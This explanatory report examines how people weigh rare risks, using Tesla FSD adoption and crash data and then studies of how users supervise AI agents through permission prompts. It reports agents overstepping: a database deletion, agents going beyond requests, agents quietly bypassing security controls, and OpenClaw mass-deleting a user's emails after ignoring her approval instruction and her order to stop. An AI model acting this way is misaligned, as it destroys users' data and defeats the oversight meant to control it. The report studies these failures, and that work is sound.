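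Users may trust an AI agent's accuracy less because it often writes slightly wrong code, yet also become less careful about the risk of it deleting a database because it has never done so. The developers who told Stack Overflow that they used AI tools more and trusted them less may have been in this position.

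## Who pays for driver assistance, and how they use it

Most Americans say they are afraid to ride in a driverless car, but a growing number of drivers pay for a system that does nearly all the driving while they supervise. Tesla had 1.74 million paying customers for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as at the end of 2021. Over the same period, US regulators investigated deaths in cars that were using Tesla's systems. FSD is therefore a large example of people buying a tool that can kill them, but the available figures are consistent with several explanations of why they buy it.

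### How many people pay

The customer counts below come from The Driven's *Tesla FSD subscription data reveals over 1 million users*, and the miles come from Teslarati. Both outlets took their figures from Tesla. The last column is the year's miles divided by the number of customers.

| Year | Paying customers at year end | Miles driven on FSD | Miles per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 400,000 | 6 million | 15 |
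| 2022 | 500,000 | 80 million | 160 |
| 2023 | 600,000 | 670 million | 1,100 |
| 2024 | 800,000 | 2.25 billion | 2,800 |
| 2025 | 1.1 million | 4.25 billion | 3,900 |

The averages are rough, partly because people on free trials also add miles. But they show that most customers in 2021 had paid for the system before they could use it on city streets, which Tesla allowed only a small group of testers to do. So we can learn little from that year's 400,000 customers about how people weigh the risk of using it.

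Tesla's count of "active" subscriptions does not measure how much owners use the software. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it includes upfront payments and monthly subscriptions but not free trials. An owner who bought the software years ago and rarely switches it on can therefore count the same as one who uses it every day.

At the end of 2025, 70% of these customers had bought the software outright, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. The other 330,000 or so paid by the month. By the third quarter of 2026, monthly subscribers made up half of the total, or about 870,000, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. Monthly subscribers account for roughly five in six of the customers Tesla gained in those nine months.

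Subscribing to FSD monthly is a much smaller commitment than buying it. Tesla once charged up to $15,000 for the software, then cut the price to $8,000 in 2024 and halved the monthly fee to $99. At that rate, a subscriber would take more than 12 years to spend $15,000. In early 2026 Tesla began phasing out outright sales. It also stopped including automatic steering with new cars in North America, so a buyer who wants only basic help on the highway now has to subscribe to FSD.

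Growth sped up after these changes. Tesla gained about 60,000 customers in the last quarter of 2025 and 180,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). It then gained 200,000 in the second quarter and 260,000 in the third. The new terms probably helped, but Tesla also improved the software and won approval to offer it in more countries, so we can't say how much each contributed.

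Tesla said that over 55% of its new cars in North America came with an FSD subscription in the second quarter of 2026. Stumpf reports that the share reached 75% in the third quarter, even though consumers largely reject other car subscriptions. *Over 55% of Tesla's new North America deliveries now include FSD* (Juurikas, 2026) describes the subscription as "something closer to a default configuration choice", so some buyers may have chosen it without much thought.

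These shares also don't show how many people keep paying. If 5% of subscribers cancelled each month, 54% of a month's new subscribers would remain after a year. If 10% cancelled, 28% would remain. Tesla has not published its cancellation rate. That rate would be a better measure of demand than the number of new subscribers, because people who renew have used FSD and still think it is worth $99, while someone who orders it with a car may never have tried it.

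The 1.74 million customers equal about 17% of the roughly 10.2 million cars Tesla has ever delivered. The share was also about 17% at the end of 2021, when Tesla had delivered about 2.3 million cars, but it had fallen to 12% by the end of 2025. The steady rise in customers before 2026 therefore came largely from Tesla selling more cars. These shares understate demand where FSD is available, because many of the newer cars went to countries that had not approved it.

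Tesla has a strong reason to make its count of FSD subscriptions as large as possible. InsideEVs reports that reaching 10 million is one of the milestones in Elon Musk's pay package. Electrek points out that Tesla began publishing the count only after it became part of that package.

### Super Cruise

General Motors sells a comparable system called Super Cruise. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads GM has mapped, mostly highways, while a camera checks that they are watching the road. GM reported more than 500,000 active subscribers in October 2025, about half as many customers as Tesla had for FSD. GM usually includes the first three years in the price of the option, so some of these subscribers have yet to decide whether to renew.

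According to EVMagz, GM expected more than $200 million in revenue from Super Cruise in 2025, or about $400 per subscriber, a third of the price of a year of FSD. GM doesn't call it self-driving, so many people seem willing to pay for relief from steering without a promise that the car will one day drive itself. Fortune (2026) reports that GM plans to let drivers take their eyes off the highway too, starting with one Cadillac model in 2028.

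EVMagz also reports that drivers had covered about 700 million hands-free miles without a reported crash. This is hard to take literally, because American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or more than 1,300 over that distance. Highways are safer than other roads, but other drivers would still sometimes hit a car using Super Cruise. The claim probably leaves out crashes that GM does not blame on the system.

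### Deaths and investigations

In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to play a part. In more than half of the crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, but crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

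In October 2024 NHTSA also began investigating FSD itself, examining four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened an investigation of about 3 million cars with FSD over traffic-signal violations (Quartz, *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost*). The agency had received 58 reports of traffic violations, 14 of which involved crashes.

In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further US cases from filings with NHTSA. The public versions of these filings are redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn about each crash.

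To calculate a failure rate from a list of deaths, we also need to know how many miles people drove with the same system over the same period. People drove 4.25 billion miles on FSD in 2025. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving over that distance would include about 51 deaths. Ten or twenty fatal crashes in a year would therefore not show that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. They would not show that it is safer either, because people may use FSD for easier miles than the average, and the list may be incomplete. Records that combine Autopilot with FSD also don't match the FSD miles in the table, which leave out driving on Autopilot.

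Crash counts also depend on how companies report crashes. NHTSA requires a manufacturer to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not the system was at fault. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may hear of a crash only when a customer complains. A company that detects more of its crashes will look more dangerous.

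### Whether supervised driving is safer

Tesla says FSD makes driving much safer. In November 2025 it reported one major collision per 5 million miles with FSD in use, compared with one per 700,000 miles for the average American driver. If the comparison were fair, a driver using FSD would have about one-seventh the usual risk, and buyers would not be trading safety for convenience.

An average can be misleading when people use the system on different roads from those they drive themselves. In this invented example, the system makes every kind of road 20% more dangerous:

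| | Crashes per million highway miles | Crashes per million city miles | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0.5 | 2.0 | 40% | 1.40 |
| Driver with system | 0.6 | 2.4 | 90% | 0.78 |

The overall crash rate is 44% lower with the system because people use it mostly on highways, where crashes are less common. Tesla also publishes separate results for driving off the highway, which partly corrects for this. But drivers can still use FSD on easy city streets and take over on hard ones.

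The cars and drivers also differ. The average American car is about 12 years old, while many cars with FSD are new and have automatic emergency braking. Tesla owners may also be older, richer or more careful than the average driver. A fairer test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on similar roads, with the system on and off. Even then, drivers might switch it off in heavy rain, which would make the manual miles more dangerous on average.

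Independent studies of other systems have found much less benefit. In 2024, IIHS and a sister organisation that analyses insurance claims compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that it prevented more crashes than features such as emergency braking already did. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, like power windows, rather than a safety technology.

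These studies do not directly contradict Tesla, because they covered simpler systems from other companies. They also compared cars that had the system with cars that did not, regardless of how often drivers used it. If a system halves the crash rate but people use it for only a tenth of their miles, total crashes fall by 5%, which is hard to detect. The results are still a reason to doubt a sevenfold improvement based on a comparison with average drivers.

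Tesla's figure also depends on how well drivers supervise. Suppose they now catch 99 out of 100 dangerous errors. If they caught only 90, they would have a major collision every 500,000 miles instead of every 5 million, which is worse than the American average. A buyer who hears that FSD is seven times safer and stops watching the road could lose all of that benefit.

### How closely drivers watch the road

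In 2022, IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems, all of which require the driver to pay attention. 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

About four in ten users of Super Cruise and Autopilot also said the system had at some point locked them out during a drive, which happens when a driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. These drivers had been warned, so it is unlikely that they behaved this way because they didn't know they had to supervise the system.

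The survey recorded what people said at one point in time. In an earlier study of how behaviour changes, IIHS and MIT researchers lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks and filmed them driving. Half had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which helps with both steering and speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

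The drivers seem to have grown complacent, like the people who monitored a reliable machine in the flight-simulator experiment. But a month in an unfamiliar car also teaches people how it works, so some drivers may have learned when it was fairly safe to relax. None of the filmed lapses was bound to cause a crash.

IIHS published two more month-long studies in 2024. In one, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to do other things at the wheel than when they drove unaided. In the other, 14 people drove a Tesla on Autopilot for a total of more than 12,000 miles and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel. The more urgent warnings became less common after the first week, which suggests that drivers had learned how to keep the warnings from escalating.

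A driver who has learned to touch the wheel at the right moment isn't necessarily watching the road. IIHS found that people fitted other activities between warnings. But the warnings did bring their attention back, so stricter reminders might keep drivers more alert. The studies are too small to show how many drivers behave this way, and the cars were older than those Tesla sells now. FSD relies more than Autopilot did on a camera that watches the driver's face, and it makes fewer mistakes, so drivers might supervise it better or worse.

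In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems and gave 11 of them, including Autopilot and FSD, its lowest grade. Super Cruise received the next grade up, although its users had been the most comfortable in the 2022 survey. Drivers may trust Super Cruise because it monitors them more closely, or because it lets them take their hands off the wheel.

### What buyers could know

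Tesla's terms state clearly that FSD needs supervision. The product's name now includes the word "Supervised", and a footnote in Tesla's report reads "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous". Buyers can learn from these warnings that the system can make mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

In December 2025, a California administrative law judge found that Tesla had misled consumers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for its driver assistance. That month, Elon Musk said that the newest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting at the wheel. A customer could reasonably trust his statement over the fine print about what the system can do.

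However, a misleading name can't fully explain drivers' confidence. The users most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving had Super Cruise, whose name implies much less. They may have become confident by using the system, which keeps the car in its lane for miles while their hands are off the wheel.

Buyers who looked for the failure rate would also struggle to find it. Tesla publishes collisions per mile, but not how often a driver has to take over to prevent a crash. Independent researchers have no direct access to Tesla's driving data, and the public crash reports are redacted. Natalizumab patients could learn the estimated risk of PML for people with similar test results, but a Tesla buyer has only the company's figures and a list of crashes with no matching mileage.

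Tesla's summer 2026 software release lets customers view and share "Self-Driving Stats", which show how much they use FSD. Tesla says this makes FSD "more social and interactive". Such figures resemble the summaries of past results that led people to take more risks in Yechiam and colleagues' experiments. Driving 5,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence of safety, because an average American driver would cover the same distance without a major collision more than 99% of the time.

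### Four reasons to buy

Customers may find the convenience worth the risk. Suppose a customer uses FSD for 4,000 miles a year, or about 130 hours, and would pay $12 an hour to be relieved of steering and braking. That relief is worth $1,560 a year, $372 more than the subscription costs. At a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, $372 would compensate for an extra annual risk of death of about 1 in 38,000.

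At the average US death rate, driving 4,000 miles carries about a 1 in 21,000 risk of death, if we count every death as the driver's own. So the customer would still come out slightly ahead if FSD made those miles 50% deadlier. This calculation leaves out injuries and the extra danger to other people, and for someone who values the relief at only $9 an hour, the subscription would cost more than it's worth even if FSD added no risk. But a well-informed person could think the system is somewhat dangerous and still subscribe.

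Other customers may believe that FSD makes them safer, and might buy it even if supervising the car were as much work as driving it. This belief could well be true for an older driver with slow reactions, or a tired one on a long trip. Tesla's statistics provide some support for it, although they are weaker evidence than they seem. If these customers are wrong, they considered the risk but misjudged it.

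Underweighting could also explain why people subscribe and why their attention slips. Every new Tesla comes with a free month of FSD, and a typical customer might drive 330 miles with it in that time. Even if FSD were ten times as dangerous as an average driver, more than 99% of customers would enjoy its convenience every day that month without experiencing its main risk, a major collision.

However, drivers get some warning that owners of rarely failing tools usually don't. When FSD drifts towards a kerb or misreads a junction, the driver sees the mistake and can correct it. A customer who takes over every few days has good evidence that the system needs watching. As the software improves, drivers correct it less often and lose this reminder before the system is good enough to drive alone. The owners TechSpot describes who use FSD for 95% of their trips may be in this position, though heavy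 use doesn't show whether they are watching the road.

The fourth possibility is that buyers misunderstand the systems, and the IIHS survey is the best-known evidence for this. But someone who is "comfortable" treating a car as self-driving may know that it isn't, and may accept the risk of a few seconds of inattention on an empty highway. The survey also covered people who already used the systems regularly, so it can't show what they believed when they bought their cars.

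Tesla's count of active subscriptions doesn't distinguish between these four kinds of customer, and if the price fell to $50 a month, more people of every kind might sign up. Some customers also pay partly because they hope the same subscription will one day let them stop supervising, and they may hardly use the system today.

Crash records don't distinguish between the four either. A driver who took a reasonable risk and one who misunderstood the system could have the same accident, and most drivers of both kinds will never have one. The decline in attention is also ambiguous, since drivers may be underweighting a rare danger or correctly learning that the system needs less help than they first thought.

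Researchers could get better evidence by asking new buyers, before they use the system, how often they expect to crash with and without FSD, and then giving a random half of them a reliable estimate. If many of that half cancelled or watched the road more closely, misjudging the risk would be an important reason for their original choice. If they carried on as before, they either found the trade-off acceptable or ignored the estimate, and how closely they watched the road after a near miss might help show which. Tesla could run this study with its own customers, since it already knows who renews and has cameras that monitor whether drivers are looking at the road.

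## How users supervise AI agents

Tesla requires drivers using Full Self-Driving to watch the road for the whole trip, but people who use AI agents have more choice about how closely to supervise them. Coding agents usually show a permission prompt before they run a command or change a file, and wait for the user to approve or reject the action. A user can read every prompt, tell the agent to stop asking about some kinds of action, or turn the prompts off and check only the finished work. The software records these choices, so they are better evidence than survey answers of how careful people are. However, someone who turns the prompts off may have grown complacent or found a better use for their attention.

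### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

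Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had not simply become complacent. Anthropic defines a turn as the work an agent does from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise. A new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

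A sensible user might stop reading every prompt because reading them all can cost more than the damage it prevents. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions per task, and the user needs ten seconds to judge each one. If the user's time is worth $50 an hour, reading all the prompts costs about $14 per task. If the agent destroys $20,000 of data once in 10,000 tasks, the average loss is $2 per task, so even a user who caught every dangerous action would spend $14 to save $2. But if only five of the 100 actions could do serious damage, reading just those five prompts would cost about 70 cents and could prevent the same losses.

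Most actions do seem to be harmless. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the risk adds up over a long task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. A Claude model also classified these actions, and it could not always tell real ones from tests.

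People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that people were paying attention to the quality of the work, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

A user also has to stop a harmful action before the agent finishes it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have interrupted it unless they were already watching and understood at once what was happening. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI systems. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved systems that were working largely on their own. News reports don't show how often such failures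 happen, but they do show that interruption, which can work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, can fail completely when it runs a single destructive command.

The rise in interruptions could also have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This isn't necessarily careless, since the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds and many turns need no correction.

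The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study compared accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have preferred automatic approval from the start, so this could be a selection effect, as with robotaxi riders.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they had good reason to intervene less. But a higher success rate on difficult programming is weak evidence of how often the agent does something disastrous, and a few months of ordinary work probably wouldn't reveal that.

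People also seem to supervise agents least on the most complex tasks. When customers' agents performed the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which may explain this better than a belief that complex tasks are safe.

### What people miss when they approve

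Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

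Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. A user who rejected 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only about 3% of the harmful ones.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan is easier to judge than a computer command, and a user may reject a plan only because they want a different approach. The difference between 3% and 39% therefore exaggerates how much more carefully people read plans.

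To measure how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

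If real users were like these testers, prompts would prevent only about one disaster in seven. Someone who bought an agent expecting to catch nine dangerous actions in ten would have more than eight times as many disasters as they planned for.

But real users may behave differently. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, but one who had already approved thousands of harmless requests might read less carefully than someone in a short study. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which did much better than the testers.

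The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If some testers clicked through everything quickly, they would have reached 50 prompts sooner and made up more of the late group. Part of the decline could then reflect who was in each group, although boredom or growing confidence could easily explain it too.

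If the decline is real, asking less often could make people safer. Suppose a user catches 5% of dangerous commands when asked about every command, but 17% of the ones they see when asked rarely. Rare prompts would protect this user better if they covered at least 30% of the dangerous commands, because 17% of 30% is just over 5%. If they covered only 10%, the user would catch less than 2%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was less than half that in flagged sessions that used the automated check. Flagged sessions are not typical, and people may choose different settings for different work, so these figures show that harmful actions get past human approval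 but not how often.

People without software experience also let agents go too far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated agent that took actions beyond their requests. Some approved each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance on matters such as spending, sending and deleting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the results for all 113 participants, reports that the written rules blocked less of this overreach than either alternative, and that people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Some may have been happy with the extra help, since going beyond a request isn't always harmful.

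### Careful about code, less careful about commands

The same person can be careful about one part of an agent's work and careless about another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing code can't make up for this, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

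Surveyed developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. One possible reason is that heavy users hear about more incidents and tire of seeing more prompts, but the survey can't distinguish this from other explanations. The researchers recruited participants mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the sample doesn't represent all developers. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that people who know about a danger will act on it.

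Convenience seems to be a large part of the explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper argues that these users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Even if that is their reason, the trade may not be a good one.

Users need to know what they are approving to make a good trade. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For instance, a request to run a setup program looks routine, but the program can contain any instructions. A user could read that prompt carefully and still approve a disastrous command, so more careful reading would not solve the whole problem.

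Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer such requests. Most of the factors that mattered to them were sensible, such as how much an action could affect, whether it fitted the task and what would happen if it went wrong. They also looked less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. A rushed user may have a good reason to check less, because time is harder to spare before a deadline, but the deadline doesn't reduce the harm from a deleted database.

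Salerno and colleagues also warn that someone who keeps approving the same request may be tired of being asked and may not want the agent to take that action every time. This complicates any attempt to infer from people's clicks which risks they accept. If a user approves 200 file deletions in a row, the last 50 approvals may be very weak evidence of that user's preferences.

Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were requests for limits on what an agent can do, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them. These features would reduce the damage from mistakes the user misses, so people who ask for them seem to recognise that they will miss some.

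### Judging a failure after living through it

Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a failure took it less seriously and were more willing to delegate again, although one might expect them to supervise more closely. The 73 participants each judged five of 23 types of failure, giving 365 sets of ratings. In 187 cases the participant had experienced the failure, in 114 they had not but thought it plausible, and in 64 they thought it implausible.

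Mittal and colleagues see a parallel with the description-experience gap. But in most experiments on that gap, people discounted a rare loss they had seldom or never seen, whereas here they discounted failures that had happened to them. They may have learned that a failure was easy to repair, or they may have had a mild failure and underestimated how bad a severe one would be.

The study is also correlational, so the failures may not have changed anyone's opinion. People who aren't bothered by mistakes probably use agents more, so they experience more mistakes.

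The study would also have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure, and that alone could produce the 0.6-point gap that Mittal and colleagues found. Suppose 30 out of 100 users rate a failure 5 out of 5 for seriousness and the other 70 rate it 3, for an average of 3.6. The failure then happens to all of them, and the 30 who rated it 5 give up on agents. A researcher who later surveys the remaining 70 will find an average of 3.0, which is 0.6 points lower than the average among similar people who never had the failure, even though nobody has changed their mind.

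The participants also thought that more serious failures would generally be harder to notice. Across the 23 types of failure, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Of the 17 people who rated agents getting round security controls, 5 said it had happened to them, compared with 13 of the 16 who rated excessive flattery or apology.

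But people can only report failures they noticed. A user whose agent quietly bypassed a security control would probably say that it had never happened. Experience with agents may therefore teach people mostly about visible, fairly minor failures and give them a false idea of what a serious one looks like.

People also remember few of the failures they do notice. Before showing participants any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations on a task. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. Nobody mentioned flattery, although most of those who later rated it had experienced it. A survey that only asks users what has gone wrong will miss many failures.

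Experienced users described practical ways of dealing with failures. One participant now checks every change before saving it instead of relying on the agent's summary. Such habits could justify taking the failures less seriously. But the most common suggestion from people who had experienced a failure was to change the agent's instructions (36% of their suggestions). People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Changing the instructions works only if the agent follows them, whereas restricting permissions can stop the agent even when it misunderstands.

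### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers and control by text message. It can read and send email, manage a calendar, browse the web and run programs. Its developer released it in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it spread quickly and was most useful when it had complete access to a person's digital life. That access also makes it dangerous, because the agent can delete or leak the person's email.

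Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. SlashGear's *The Hottest New AI Agent Is Here* reports that OpenClaw's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had over two million visitors in a week. By July 2026, the project had more than 370,000 GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks. Someone can add a star without installing the software, so these numbers measure interest more than use. OpenClaw is also open-source, so its popularity doesn't show how much people would pay for such a tool.

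OpenClaw's users had been warned repeatedly about its risks. According to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), the research firm Gartner called its security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is "not appropriate to run"* reports that Microsoft advised against running it on an ordinary personal or work computer. The Dutch data protection authority warned organisations not to use agents like OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*.

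Many users seem to have ignored this advice or never seen it. James Wilson, a technology editor at a security news programme, told Krebs on Security that far too many people were installing OpenClaw on their own devices without isolating it first. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of installations whose control pages were open to anyone on the internet. Even someone who accepts the risk of an occasional mistake has little reason to leave the control page exposed, so these users probably misunderstood the danger. But O'Reilly didn't count the people who had set it up safely.

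Others took some precautions. Security Boulevard reports that users bought Mac Minis, small desktop computers, to run AI models at home and keep their data off company servers. A separate computer can protect the files on someone's main one, but not an email account that the agent can reach over the internet.

*Assistant or Actor?* gives a closer view of what new users want from such an agent. Twenty computer science students, none of whom had used OpenClaw before, gave it five everyday tasks and rated each on a scale of 1 to 5:

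| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email itself was good enough. The paper calls this reaction "delegation regret". One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for review. The assignment had higher stakes, yet students were content to let the agent check it without asking, because they could verify its answer before submitting anything.

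The students therefore wanted to approve the action they couldn't undo and be left alone for most of the rest, which is roughly what well-targeted supervision requires. But they had only one email to approve, sent from a test account during a 45-minute session. The tester study suggests that their attention might fade if the agent asked them to approve 50 emails. They also rated the email as less successful than the other results, so their lower trust may partly reflect the email's quality.

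Although 18 of the 20 people thought OpenClaw was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, none ruled out using it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Keeping to low-risk tasks is a sensible way to limit the damage, if the nine still do so as they get used to the agent.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend, so she knew far more about the risks of AI agents than most users. For weeks she tried the agent OpenClaw on what she called a "toy inbox", where it worked well. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it began deleting emails in bulk. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but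 it continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Yue explained that her real inbox was much larger than the test one. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the agent replaces earlier text with a summary. In this case, the summary left out her instruction to wait for approval. She had already deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, though she thought she might have missed some.

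She called it a "rookie mistake" and said the successful trial had made her overconfident. This is a different error from trusting a tool because a rare failure has not happened yet. If the small inbox never filled the model's memory, this failure could not have happened there, and even a year of successful trials would have given her no evidence about it. A trial on a full-sized copy of her real inbox would have been much more informative.

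## What this predicts about demand for AI agents

People who only read about a rare failure often give it too much weight, and people who use a tool without trouble tend to give it too little. By applying the break-even rule to these findings, we can project who will use AI agents and how closely they will supervise them. The projection is an inference that uses invented numbers, but its predictions can be tested.

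### Extending the break-even rule

The original rule describes when use pays. To describe when people will actually use an agent, it needs two more terms:

b > w × p × s × L + m

Here w is the decision weight divided by the probability, and m is the cost of supervising one task. As before, b is the benefit, p is the failure rate, L is the loss and s is the user's share of that loss. Someone with a w of 1 weights the failure by its actual probability, while someone with a w of 3 acts as if it were three times as likely as it is.

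Suppose an agent saves $5 per task but causes a $100,000 loss once in 10,000 tasks. If the user doesn't supervise the agent and bears the whole loss, the average loss is $10 per task. The rule becomes 5 > 10 × w, so the user will run the agent if w is below one half. A user with a w of 0.4 will therefore run it and lose a net average of $5 per task.

Changing one term at a time moves this threshold:

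| Situation | Person uses the agent if w is below |
|---|---|
| $5 benefit, user bears the whole loss, no supervision | 0.5 |
| Benefit rises to $10 | 1.0 |
| User bears half of the loss | 1.0 |
| User bears a tenth of the loss | 5.0 |
| Supervision costs $2.50 and catches nothing | 0.25 |
| Supervision costs 83 cents and catches nine errors in ten | 4.2 |
| Supervision costs 83 cents and catches 13.6% of errors | 0.48 |

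Doubling an agent's benefit has the same effect as halving the user's share of the loss when it fails. But the share can probably change more, because a promise of refunds could immediately cut it from the whole loss to almost nothing, while few improvements make an agent ten times as useful.

The last two rows use a lower p because supervision prevents some errors. A good check makes the agent acceptable even to someone who exaggerates the danger fourfold. If users catch only as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, the check will seem not quite worth doing.

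Which term matters most depends on how the person sees the risk. For someone whose w is close to zero, the failure rate, the loss and the user's share of it barely affect the choice, which depends almost entirely on whether the benefit exceeds the cost of supervision. Making the agent ten times safer would not win this customer, but removing a permission prompt might. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives a w of about 17 for a stated risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone with that weight who bore the whole loss would feel the risk as a cost of $170 per task, so a $5 saving would seem worthwhile only if they bore less than 3% of the loss. Refunds should therefore attract people who fear the risk, because they reduce the user's share of the loss.

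### From a first warning to a failure

The same agent can show how one user might change over time. The user can run it unchecked or spend 83 cents' worth of time on a check that catches nine in ten errors, which reduces the true average loss from $10 to $1 per task. The values of w below are invented.

| Stage | w | Risk and effort as felt, unchecked | Risk and effort as felt, with checks | Choice | True average gain per task |
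|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading a warning | 3 | $30.00 | $3.83 | Use with checks | $3.17 |
| After some trouble-free use | 0.4 | $4.00 | $1.23 | Use with checks | $3.17 |
| After long trouble-free use | 0.05 | $0.50 | $0.88 | Use unchecked | −$5.00 |
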